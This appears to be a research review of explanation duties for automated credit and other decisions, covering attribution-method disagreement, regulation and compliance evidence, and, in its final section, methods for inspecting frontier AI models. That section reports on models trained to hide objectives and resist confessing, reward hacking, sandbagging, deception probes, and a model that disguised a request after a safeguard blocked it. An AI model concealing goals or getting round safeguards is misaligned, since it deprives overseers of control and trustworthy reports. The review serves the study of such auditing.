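The prediction cost is the number of bits needed to pick out the correct output using the model's probabilities, so it is low when the model predicts well. The complexity on the right is the length of the shortest program that produces the correct output from the input. A computer can recover the model's probabilities from a completely faithful explanation, so the explanation and the bits that pick out the correct output together form such a program. Their combined length therefore can't be less than the complexity. If no short program can produce good answers, a model that predicts them well can't have a short and completely faithful explanation. This applies even to a complete account of how the model might respond to a single prompt.

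This result fills a gap in Rao's argument. A model can have a high K(f) because its developer made it needlessly complicated, in which case the bank can replace it with a simpler one. If the task itself is complex in Suzuki and Wang's sense, no equally good simple model exists. Nobody has proven whether writing ordinary language is such a task. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that nobody can realistically calculate its complexity, and they hypothesize that no short program will match a large language model. Their reason is that text generators didn't perform well enough until large models arrived.

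They also don't address explanations that are almost faithful, which might be much shorter. They advise that AI governance should assume explanations are always incomplete. This is sensible for language models but too broad for lending, where a points table fully explains the scores it produces.

A bank could combine the two kinds of model. A language model might extract an applicant's income and debts from her documents, and a points table would turn those figures into a score. She could check the points and compare the extracted figures with her own records. If the income figure was wrong, she could have it corrected without knowing why the language model misread it.

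## Who chooses the explanation when methods disagree?

A lender usually chooses how to explain its own decisions. Regulation B lets creditors choose how to select their reasons, and the European laws don't specify a method. Accepted methods can give different reasons for the same refusal, so a lender that can choose the method has some choice over the reason it gives. This problem arises even with a model that can be stated in one sentence, so it is separate from the unavoidable error in short explanations of very complex models.

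### One refusal, three correct explanations

Suppose the bank's model refuses a loan if and only if the applicant has both a missed payment and a short credit history. One applicant has both, so the model refuses her. Let 1 stand for a refusal and 0 for an approval.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines a simple version of the Shapley values behind SHAP. This version replaces a single reference applicant's details with the actual applicant's, one at a time and in every order.

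The calculation starts with a reference applicant who has neither problem. If the missed payment is added first, the output stays at 0 because the history is still long. Adding the short history then raises the output to 1, so the short history gets all the blame. In the other order, the missed payment gets all the blame, so on average each gets half.

If the reference applicant has a missed payment but a long history, the two files already match on the missed payment. Replacing that entry changes nothing, so the applicant's short history gets all the blame in both orders. If the reference applicant has a short history but no missed payment, the missed payment gets all the blame instead.

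| Reference applicant has | Blame for missed payment | Blame for short history |
|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only a missed payment | 0 | 1 |
| Only a short history | 1 | 0 |

All three results are correct by the method's rules. The shares always add up to the gap between the two applicants, and an entry that makes no difference to the comparison gets a share of zero. An examiner who reset each entry to its reference value would find that the model's output changed exactly as each calculation implied.

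In practice, SHAP usually averages over a group of reference applicants, which gives the bank finer control over the explanation. If half the group has neither problem, 40% have only a missed payment and 10% have only a short history, SHAP assigns 0.65 of the blame to the short history and 0.35 to the missed payment. Swapping the 40% and the 10% reverses these shares.

The choice matters to the applicant. If the missed payment is a clerical error, a letter that mentions only her short history gives her no reason to look for the error, although correcting it would have got her the loan. Under Regulation B, a lender must list every principal factor, so an examiner could object to the letter. But the lender could reply that its method gave the missed payment a share of zero.

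The bank's choice of explanation is limited. In this version of the calculation, no reference applicant could make her income a reason for the decision, because the model doesn't use income.

### Is there a right comparison?

*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) recommends choosing the reference group to match the question. If an applicant asks why the bank refused her when it approved others, approved applicants are a sensible choice. But the bank must still decide which approved applicants to use.

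*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* gives a simulated example of an applicant who has a recent serious delinquency and is using 53% of her available revolving credit, such as credit cards. When she is compared with a broad sample of applicants who narrowly passed, her delinquency contributes most to her worse score. Her revolving credit use contributes most when the comparison is instead with passing applicants whose delinquency histories are more like hers and who use 27% of their credit on average, even though her record and the model are the same. Regulation B's official interpretations accept a comparison with applicants who only just passed, but this doesn't settle which reason ranks first.

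Sarpong and Commey partly defend the methods. They argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that asking which of two explanations is correct is usually the wrong question because each depends on its own assumptions. The three explanations above each depend on their own assumptions, but a refusal letter rarely states them. "Your credit history is too short" sounds like the reason for the refusal, when it only explains why the applicant did worse than somebody else with a missed payment.

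### How often do explanations disagree?

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US companies, 21 of whom had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One described a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy counted towards refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

The group then tested six methods on four datasets. Disagreement was stronger on the German credit data, which has 20 inputs, than on the COMPAS data, which has seven. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. On images, however, LIME and a version of SHAP produced similar rankings, with a correlation of about 0.90.

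The choice of model can also change the explanation. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) applied the same explanation method to different models that made identical predictions, using 24 datasets. In 35.4% of comparisons, the correlation between the models' SHAP rankings was below 0.5. Rankings were much more similar between models of the same type than between models of different types, such as decision trees and linear models. A bank could therefore change the reasons it gives applicants by switching to another type of model, even if it refused the same people.

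This is a preprint by a single researcher. A low correlation across all the inputs doesn't mean the top reasons differ. Two models can also reach the same decisions in different ways, in which case both sets of reasons may be faithful.

The way a bank records an input also affects the explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared SHAP values for a continuous input with those for the same input grouped into ranges. In up to 94% of cases, the values changed a lot in size although the predicted class stayed the same. The same input still mattered most, so a letter listing the main reasons might not change. LIME's rankings changed more when the researchers reran it than when they grouped the input.

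*GRANITE* (2026) cites two main reasons that methods disagree: they divide responsibility differently when inputs matter in combination, as the missed payment and short history do, and they treat correlated inputs differently. Some versions of SHAP can attribute part of a refusal to a postcode that the model never uses, if the postcode is correlated with an input the model does use. A US lender couldn't give the postcode as a reason, because Regulation B limits the stated reasons to factors the system actually scored.

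*GRANITE* reduces disagreement by dividing cases into groups within which the methods give similar answers. This wouldn't settle the loan example, because the applicant has both a short history and a missed payment and could be grouped by either. Grouping by short history would leave only the missed payment as the reason, and grouping by missed payment would leave only the short history, so whoever chose the grouping would also choose the reason.

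### How do people choose between explanations?

Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations from different methods for the same prediction. When the explanations disagreed, participants strongly favoured some methods, choosing SHAP 66.7% of the time and one of the less familiar methods 7% of the time. In about a third of responses, participants cited a method's theory or how recent it was. In another third, they said that one explanation matched their intuition better, a criterion that favours plausible explanations over faithful ones.

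Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to decide, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. The paper reports that 86% relied on arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do, but that is 12 people, which is weak evidence about the profession. The participants also seem to have chosen explanations out of habit, not to hide anything.

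Measures of faithfulness also disagree, although measuring it seems the best of these approaches. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine three measures, including comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness tests whether removing the inputs named in the explanation lowers the model's score. Sufficiency tests whether keeping only those inputs leaves the score unchanged.

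Suppose the bank's letter names only the missed payment, and we remove an input by replacing it with the value for an applicant who has neither problem. The letter gets the best possible score on comprehensiveness, because removing the missed payment turns the refusal into an approval. But it gets the worst possible score on sufficiency, because keeping only the missed payment also produces an approval. A letter that names both problems passes both tests.

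Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of their three measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the general idea of faithfulness leaves some choices open and that the setting can justify some of them, but they don't conclude that faithfulness is meaningless. They examine a US bank's proposed procedure for choosing the reasons in its refusal letters, and find that the rules and purpose of the letters support some of the bank's choices but leave others unresolved. In the loan example, the duty to list every principal factor is a good argument for naming both problems.

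Agreement between explanation methods can't replace a test of whether the explanations are faithful to the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats agreement as something developers can train a model to produce, so a regulator who accepted it as proof of faithfulness might be rewarding developers for that training.

### When the bank and the applicant want different things

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that the freedom to choose an explanation matters most when the provider and the recipient have opposing interests. An engineer debugging her own model wants the most informative explanation and can compare several. A bank that has refused a loan expects the applicant to use the explanation against it, so it has a reason to prefer one that is hard to contest.

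Bordt and colleagues start from the premise that required explanations should give people grounds for trust and let them contest a decision or do better next time. A false explanation does none of these things. But they argue that there is generally no single true reason for a complicated model's decision. The provider can choose the explanation method, its settings, the model and the reference data, and outsiders can't show that one reasonable choice is more correct than another. In one of their examples, changing the reference group from one part of the population to all of it shifts almost all the attributed influence from one input to another.

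Decision-makers can also choose among explanations that describe what would have changed the decision. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 such explanations for each person in the German credit data. The Court of Justice suggested this kind of explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, but the bank still chooses which true statement to send. It could tell the applicant in the loan example that a longer history would have got her the loan, without mentioning that a clean payment record would have too.

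Developers may also deceive deliberately. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) cites research showing that they can make discriminatory models appear fair in SHAP and LIME explanations.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the provider's explanations and test the model directly, for example for discrimination. This is good advice for finding discrimination, because the examiner chooses the test. But they go too far in saying that access makes the explanations useless. Regulation B requires the stated reasons to be accurate, so an examiner has to compare the letter with the model to see whether the bank has complied. The applicant can't query the model, so the letter may be her only evidence.

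The paper also shows that banks have an opportunity and a motive to choose the explanation that suits them, but it doesn't show how they behave. A bank has some reason to be accurate, since it loses business when an error makes its model refuse good borrowers. Bordt and colleagues expect that much of their criticism does not apply to readable models, though they knew of no research on those models in adversarial settings. In the loan example, a bank willing to disclose its rule could write that it refuses applicants who have both problems, which is a complete explanation and needs no reference applicant.

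### Scoring methods against the AI Act

If regulators could say which method best suits each legal duty, providers would have less choice. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, by Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, attempts to match methods to legal duties. It rates ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, grouped under faithfulness, robustness and complexity.

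| Property | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Names only inputs that influence the output | 2 | 5 |
| Leaves out no input that does | 2 | 5 |
| Covers the model's full reasoning | 2 | 3 |
| Gives similar explanations for similar cases | 1 | 4 |
| Resists manipulation | 1 | 4 |
| Names few inputs | 3 | 3 |
| Gives detail | 2 | 3 |

The researchers then decide which properties each provision of the Act requires. A mandatory property has a weight λ of 1, a preferable one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5. After dividing the ratings by 5, they calculate a weighted average for each group of properties:

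w = Σ(λ × rating) / Σλ

The method's score for a provision is the plain average of w over the groups that the provision requires. The score is zero if the method doesn't fit the provision at all, for example because the method explains single decisions and the provision calls for a general description.

For Article 86, SHAP scores 1 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for naming few inputs, an average of 0.80. LIME scores 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6 on the same criteria, an average of 0.40.

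| Provision | Three highest scores | LIME, calculated from its ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Article 86 | SHAP 0.80, Anchors 0.68, RuleSHAP 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Articles 13 and 14 | SHAP 0.84, RuleSHAP 0.70, PDP 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Article 11 and Annex IV | SHAP 0.76, RuleSHAP 0.73, PDP 0.70 | 0, because it explains only single decisions |

Anchors produces short if-then rules for single decisions, RuleSHAP uses SHAP values to build sets of rules, and PDP plots how the average output changes with an input. Some of the rankings are very close. In the published ratings for Article 86, two other methods, CEM and DiCE, tie with RuleSHAP.

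The two decimal places suggest more precision than the ratings can support. ChatGPT supplied the first estimates and the researchers revised every one in light of the literature, so the results are expert judgements about how the ten methods compare, not measurements. The rankings held when the researchers changed the legal weights by up to 0.2, but this doesn't test the ratings themselves. Their reading of the law is also open to dispute, because Article 86 doesn't mention faithfulness or robustness.

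Sovrano and colleagues deny that their scores prove legal compliance, but they also say a score can be read as "a percentage of regulatory alignment". A bank could easily quote that phrase beside SHAP's 0.80 and omit the denial.

The ratings also don't account for the choice of reference applicant. The paper acknowledges that SHAP and LIME are sensitive to such choices, but none of the seven properties covers them. SHAP gets full marks for including every input that influences the output. Yet if the reference applicant also has a missed payment, SHAP gives the applicant's missed payment no weight, although she would have got the loan without it. A bank could use the highest-scoring method for every provision and still decide which of her two problems to mention by choosing whom to compare her with.

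## What have explanation duties achieved in practice?

Explanation duties have sometimes forced organisations to reveal how they make decisions or to test the reasons they give. In the clearest cases, a regulator or a court pressed for more than the organisation had first offered. In other cases, many organisations gave vague explanations or none. Most of the evidence comes from surveys and small studies, and no study appears to have measured whether these duties make regulators or the public overconfident in a system.

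### Missing notices and registers

An organisation can break an explanation duty by sending nothing. Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, a landlord who rejects an applicant because of a credit or tenant-screening report must tell her so and name the company that supplied it. She can then ask for a copy and dispute any errors. *Digital Denials*, a report by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, lists missing notices among the main problems with tenant screening. It draws on an April 2023 survey of attorneys, advocates and counsellors, which received 253 responses from 35 states and Washington, D.C. The National Low Income Housing Coalition's *Memo to Members*, which appears to summarise the same survey, reports that over 80% of respondents said landlords rarely sent these notices.

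People who advise renters are likely to see the worst cases, so the 80% figure doesn't measure the share of landlords who break the law. But official complaints would probably understate the problem. A renter who receives no notice may not know that the landlord used a report, so she has no reason to complain or to check the report for errors.

Public bodies have also been slow to disclose their algorithms. A 2016 French law requires public bodies to tell people when an algorithm contributed to a decision about them, and to explain its role on request. Larger bodies must also publish the rules behind their main algorithms. Official information remained so patchy that in 2024 an independent group, the Observatoire des algorithmes publics, compiled its own register of more than 70 systems. Nobody knows how many algorithms French public bodies use, so we can't tell from the register what share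 of them comply. British government policy requires departments to record their algorithms in a public register, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that only 33 records had appeared by January 2025.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, offers a comparison, although it does not require explanations of decisions. It requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to publish the results of an independent bias audit and notify candidates. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. They could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do.

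According to a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, the city agency responsible for enforcement reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential cases.

### Vague answers from insurers

European researchers have tested the GDPR's right to information about automated decisions by using it. Between December 2018 and May 2021, customers of 26 home insurers in five countries asked about the logic behind the automated pricing of their policies. Each company received one request from a real customer, so that the replies would resemble what any customer might get.

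| Country | Insurers asked | Time to reply | Information in the replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 5 | 6 to 22 days | Two gave the exact discounts in the customer's price; three gave general examples of the data they used |
| Finland | 4 | 4 to 23 days; one never replied | Two named factors such as location; one said that it used profiling but not how this affected the price |
| Netherlands | 4 | 4 to 44 days | One listed relevant data; three cited business confidentiality |
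| Poland | 6 | Two were one to two weeks late; one never replied | Four listed kinds of data; almost all called the details of their tariffs confidential |
| Sweden | 7 | 2 hours to 2.5 months | Two described the logic with examples |

Most replies listed some of the data used to set the price, usually including the customer's address, but few explained how much each item mattered. The researchers found none that showed how different data would have changed the price. In an earlier test, two Norwegian researchers, Sørum and Presthus, sent access requests to 15 consumer companies, and none explained its algorithms or automated decisions.

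These replies may be lawful even if they are unhelpful. The researchers were confident that three of the 26 insurers had broken the GDPR, two by not replying and one by taking far too long, but they could not say this with any confidence about the other 23. Some insurers denied that they made automated decisions. One Finnish company argued that a price is an offer, not a decision, and another said that an employee made the final decision. If an employee did decide, the company may have had no duty to explain and have volunteered the information it gave. Otherwise, it had avoided its duty. The customer had no way of checking whether the company's claim was true.

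Insurers would now find it harder to refuse on grounds of confidentiality because of the trade secrets rule in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (summarised in Data Protection Report's *What do organisations need to disclose to individuals about AI*, 2025). The insurance requests all predate that ruling, so they can't show whether it has improved the replies.

### Reasons that lenders had not tested

The strongest evidence of box-ticking comes from examinations of car lenders in the United States. CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) reports that some of these lenders' credit-scoring models used more than a thousand variables. The lenders had procedures for selecting the reasons in their refusal letters, but they had never validated that these procedures produced accurate results.

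The examiners ordered the lenders to test their methods. The lenders changed their procedures and submitted reports on the testing, which the examiners were still reviewing in January 2025. Because Regulation B requires reasons to be accurate, the examiners could object to an untested method without proving that a particular letter was false. This was a benefit of the duty, although applicants gained only if the new tests led to better letters.

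The CFPB doesn't report that any of the reasons were wrong or say how many lenders it examined. To keep the companies anonymous, it generally refers to "institutions" in the plural, even if a finding concerns only one. The examination therefore shows that at least one lender sent reasons it hadn't tested, but not how common this is.

The same publication reports that rules against discrimination led to more direct scrutiny of the models. Examiners found that Black and Hispanic applicants for credit cards had disproportionately negative outcomes, and that certain scoring models contributed. They used open-source methods to look for alternatives, and for most of the models they reviewed, they found ones that appeared able to reduce the disparities meaningfully while predicting about as well. The examiners then ordered the lenders to search for less discriminatory models themselves. The orders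 about refusal letters concerned how lenders chose the reasons they gave, not how the models reached their decisions.

### Do applicants understand the reasons?

An accurate letter does little for an applicant who can't understand it. VantageScore, a company that develops credit scores, surveyed more than 200 US lenders about reason codes, the standard phrases that explain a score. Experian's *Lender survey shows concern over consumer understanding of credit scores* (2014) reports that only 10% of the lenders said their customers understood the codes well. CNN Money (2014), apparently covering the same survey, reported that only 10% of lenders translated the explanations into Spanish, and that 38% thought including tips for improving a score would help.

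These figures are old and measure what lenders believed rather than what customers understood. VantageScore also had a website that explained the codes, so it had some interest in showing that people needed such a site.

PYMNTS's *63% of Cardholders Don’t Understand Credit Limit Decisions*, a survey of 2,199 cardholders, gives a similar impression but is even less direct evidence. The 63% doesn't measure how well people understand refusal letters, because the decisions include limit increases, and lenders don't have to send a refusal letter when they raise a limit. Over half of the increases were automatic.

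Lawyers and policy analysts tend to doubt that explanations are very useful. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) cites analysts who think US refusal letters rarely help people decide what to do next. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) argues that technical explanations often create a "regulatory fiction", in which companies formally comply but consumers learn nothing they can use. For example, an applicant might learn that her age contributed 40% towards a refusal, but not whether the bank was allowed to consider it. Górski wants lenders to justify the decision under legal and social norms as well as explain the model. The paper is mainly a legal argument, informed by experience of building such systems, and doesn't measure how often explanations fail in this way.

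None of these sources tracks whether applicants corrected an error, changed their finances or got a loan after a refusal. Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman's *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* provides the nearest evidence, from a field experiment with more than 400,000 student-loan borrowers. Those who received messages that their credit score was available to view made fewer late payments than the others, and their scores rose. Personal information about credit can therefore change behaviour, but a score shows how lenders rate a borrower, not why one of them refused her. The borrowers also hadn't just been refused credit, and no law required the messages.

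### When people went to court

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola used the GDPR to obtain explanations that the companies had refused to give. Uber had deactivated the accounts of several drivers whom it accused of fraud. It argued that the rules on automated decisions didn't apply because its staff had made these decisions, and an Amsterdam court accepted this in 2021. But in April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber hadn't shown the human role to be much more than symbolic, and ordered the company to explain the deactivations. In a related case, the appeal court ordered Ola to explain its use of fraud scores and earnings profiles.

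In October 2023, after the drivers had won their case, a Dutch court found that Uber had still not given two of them an adequate explanation. The court refused to cap the daily penalties, which had reached €584,000.

These cases show that a court can test a company's claim about human involvement, which the insurance customers could not do. But the drivers had a union's support and had started their cases in 2020. The rulings established only that the companies owed the drivers explanations, not that the fraud accusations were false.

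A case in Idaho exposed faults in the formula the state used to set Medicaid budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. Many of them had their support cut without an adequate explanation. The US Constitution requires a state to give people proper notice and a fair chance to object before it takes away such benefits. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued on behalf of those affected, and the state at first treated the formula as a trade secret. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal court held that the formula was too unreliable to satisfy the Constitution. According to the ACLU, about two-thirds of the state's records contained errors or made no sense, so the state threw them out before building the formula.

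The ACLU found this problem because it obtained the formula and experts examined the data behind it. Even a well-written letter of reasons would not have revealed the problem to a recipient, but the constitutional duty gave people grounds to demand the formula and data.

French campaigners had a similar success with public-records law. In 2023, the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net published source code obtained from the national family-benefits agency. The agency had used the code to score claimants and choose whom to investigate, and factors such as low income and unemployment raised a person's score. The published versions were several years old, so outsiders could criticise the agency's past scoring but could not inspect the system then in use.

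### How firms are preparing for the AI Act

Companies preparing for the AI Act describe many changes to their paperwork and procedures, but few to their models. *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), a study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, draws on 15 interviews from September and October 2025 and a workshop with 15 participants. The researchers chose interviewees from companies and civil-society groups to represent different perspectives, so the study can't show how common each view is. The German AI Association, an industry body, supported the work.

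Jungheinrich, which makes forklift trucks, complained about having to write and maintain "20 or 50 required documents". A legal-technology company said it now had to add rounds of legal review when developing a product. The online bank N26 estimated that one of the Act's main assessments overlaps by about 90% with existing German banking rules. If that is right, much of the bank's new paperwork will repeat controls it already has.

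One interviewee did describe a change in design. Empion, which makes recruitment software, said it had built "safety, testing and transparency mechanisms" into its architecture. However, the interviewee gave documentation as an example of transparency, and said the company had always considered this good engineering. The interview therefore doesn't show that the Act led Empion to build a model that is easier to understand.

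The Act may have a larger effect on which systems companies build. Hacker and colleagues found that some companies limit or avoid high-risk AI to escape the uncertainty and administrative work. This could protect people from badly explained decisions but could also deprive them of useful systems. Other companies were waiting for authorities to start enforcing the rules before complying fully. The interviewees were reacting to the Act as a whole, so the study can't separate the effect of its explanation rules.

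The study also gives an example of legal language spreading without much understanding. Tiplu, a medical-software company, said customers had begun asking it to promise that a product meets all legal requirements that may apply now or in the future. It also thought many buyers still lacked expertise in the subject. A hospital could file such a promise as evidence of safety, even though the supplier might not know which requirements apply. It is unclear from the interview whether any hospital has done this.

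Legal duties seem to influence companies' internal policies. Górski cites research on banks and their supervisors that found the law to be one of the main reasons for adopting rules on explainability. It also found that financial institutions often favour simple algorithms that their staff can work with easily. Explanation duties may encourage this preference for readable models, but convenience could also account for it.

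The AI Act interviews took place before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply, so they record plans and expectations. The EU has since postponed those rules. Hacker and colleagues don't test whether any company's explanations are accurate.

### Has anyone measured false assurance?

An untested explanation creates false assurance only if it leads someone to trust the system too much. No published study appears to have measured whether explanation duties have this effect on regulators or the public.

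Such a study would need to measure both confidence and the quality of the evidence. Researchers could show loan examiners a set of refusal letters, some with accurate reasons, some with inaccurate reasons and some with none, and ask how likely they think the lender's model is to have a serious fault. If inaccurate letters reassured the examiners as much as accurate ones, that would support the charge of false assurance. To test whether the legal duty adds to the effect, the researchers could tell only half of the examiners that the law requires the reasons to be accurate.

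The indirect evidence on regulators is mixed. The CFPB examiners did not accept the lenders' letters as proof that the reasons were accurate, and asked how the lenders knew. In New York, the city agency found one problem at companies where state auditors found 17 potential ones, so it may well have been too confident that employers were complying. But the agency's failure to detect breaches of a bias-audit law doesn't show that anybody trusted a hiring tool because of an explanation.

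There is even less evidence about the public. In the PYMNTS survey, about a third of cardholders said at least one decision in the past three years had felt unfair, as did nearly 60% of borrowers with poor credit. These people don't sound falsely reassured, but the survey didn't compare those who had received an explanation with those who hadn't.

Researchers also lack the material to check explanations independently, because they would need both real letters and the models that produced them, and lenders rarely share either. For instance, Shanklin and colleagues based their case study on a procedure that a US bank had proposed, not on letters its customers had received. In Europe, *Evaluating GDPR right to information implementation in automated insurance decisions* follows 12 people as they question German insurers. It reports that there is still too little research, from the user's point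 of view, on how companies implement this right.

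## What can inspection of a frontier model show today?

Inspecting a frontier model can sometimes reveal a hidden problem, but no current method can show that a model has none. Researchers have used evidence from inside models to uncover objectives that colleagues planted, flag deceptive answers in staged tests, and look for signs that a model recognises a test without saying so in writing. But in a comparison across 56 models, the tools that worked best used only inputs and outputs. A model's written reasoning also offers evidence of how it reaches an answer, but in September 2026 OpenAI reported that this reasoning had become less informative in its newest model.

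### Searching for a planted objective

In 2025, Anthropic tested inspection with an auditing game. Researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, and four teams tried to find it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which reuses the game, describes the target as a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 with one hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits. The model put chocolate into every recipe, asked for tips and broke coding conventions. Auditors have to identify the motivation behind these habits, not just list them.

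*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective, a form of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's answers). Seth and Sankarapu present this as a success for interpretability, because teams with interpretability tools did much better than the team without access to the training data. But this comparison can't separate the value of the tools from the value of the data.

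Anthropic has since explained that the tools in its earlier experiments helped the auditor trace the model's strange behaviour back to the training data that caused it. Such tracing is useful to a developer, but an outside inspector would need the data as well as the model. Tracing would also fail if no particular documents caused the problem.

Anthropic therefore repeated the game without the training data, using a new tool called a natural language autoencoder. It consists of two modified copies of the model. One turns an activation into a written explanation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, on the theory that a text must describe an activation well if the activation can be rebuilt from it.

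Auditors with this tool identified the hidden motivation 12% to 15% of the time. Without it, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The improvement comes from reading the model's internal state instead of its training data. Even with the tool, auditors failed at least 85% of the time to find a motivation that was certainly there.

The explanations can be wrong too. One incorrectly described a text as containing the phrase "Wearing my white jacket." Readers can catch that kind of error by checking the text, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning this way. Anthropic looks for themes that recur across explanations and tries to confirm them by other methods.

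### Do internal tools beat clever questioning?

Testing a tool on a single planted objective gives little evidence of how it would do on others. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 test models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess to it.

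An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run, it made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. This standard is generous, because an inspector who reported ten possible hidden behaviours would not have shown which, if any, the model had.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which did not examine the model's internals, raised this to 58.0%. It used another model to write varied text fragments, which the target continued outside the usual chat format, where its training not to confess had less effect. Similar tools that wrote part of the target's reply for it, or had it write the user's next message, reached 51.6% and 53.2%.

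Tools that used the model's internals helped mainly on the easiest targets. For models that had learned from documents and received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession, they raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they made the agent slightly worse on average. One tool, which altered activations to make the model more honest, cut overall success to 22.3%. The altered models often reported faults they didn't have, which the agent then wasted time investigating.

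This is evidence against relying on today's internal tools, though the agent caused some of the failure. For a model that cheated on programming tests, one tool correctly surfaced features related to competitive programming, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. A more capable investigator might have used the clue. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite an auditing game in which access to inputs and outputs was not enough to identify the sandbagging models, so better questioning can't always replace internal evidence.

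### Probes for deception

An inspector who knows what to look for can train a probe to detect it. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B's activations using simple examples of honesty and deception, then tested them on more realistic cases, including cases where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test.

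Seth and Sankarapu report that the probes achieved an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999, depending on the test. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive response higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. At a 1% false-positive rate, the probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set that 1% rate on ordinary chat data unrelated to deception. The rate could be higher for harmless text that resembles deception, such as a novelist's draft about a fraudster or an honest discussion of insider trading. The researchers call probes promising for future monitoring but conclude that current probes don't perform well enough to be a robust defence.

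Even if the false-positive rate really were 1%, it would cause problems at scale. Suppose one response in 10,000 is deceptive. Among a million responses, the probe would catch at least 95 of the 100 deceptive ones but also flag about 10,000 honest ones, so only about one flag in a hundred would be correct. A company could still use the probe to choose which responses to check with a more expensive method, but a flag alone would be poor grounds for concluding that a response is deceptive.

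Probes can also detect changes that never appear in a model's answer. Seth and Sankarapu cite research that used probes on a model as it reasoned, tracking signs that it intended to refuse a request. The signal dropped sharply before the model began its answer. Someone who read only the answer would see that the model had complied, but not that it had been close to refusing.

### The disappointment with sparse autoencoders

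Sparse autoencoders were meant to go further than probes by listing the concepts a model uses. Google DeepMind tested their practical value on a task with a clear answer, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts to one of its Gemma models. Simple linear probes did better, particularly on kinds of prompts absent from the training data. In March 2025, the company's interpretability team announced that it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

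Seth and Sankarapu cite studies in which sparse autoencoders did worse than probes, or even random baselines, on practical tasks, and steering a model with their features was fragile. In the 56-model comparison, Sheshadri and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders provided little benefit on any type of target. They helped in one case, raising the detection of a hidden bias against AI regulation from 1 of 16 runs to 8, but two of the tools that used only the model's outputs detected it in 15.

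The comparison with probes is slightly unfair to sparse autoencoders, because only probes learn from labelled examples of the property being tested. Sparse autoencoders are meant to be most useful when nobody knows what to look for, as in an audit for hidden behaviours, so their weak results in such audits count against them more than the comparison with probes does.

In the conversation *White-box Methods for AI Control* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, discusses the field's move from pursuing scientific understanding towards solving practical problems. The podcaster Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability probably dead. Anthropic has continued to pursue more ambitious methods, such as natural language autoencoders, so this was a shift at one leading laboratory, not a judgement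 shared by the whole field.

### What companies report about their own models

Companies publish a system card with each major model, describing the model's capabilities and the tests they ran. Anthropic's recent cards include evidence from the model's internals, mostly about whether the model represents its own actions as wrong or its situation as a test.

A safeguard blocked an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, from starting a process with extra permissions. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then tried to disguise the request. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that features associated with concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active during such episodes, even where the model's written reasoning was ambiguous. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for its successor, Mythos 5, similarly reports that the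 model sometimes took reckless actions to achieve a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicate it "is aware that these actions are transgressive".

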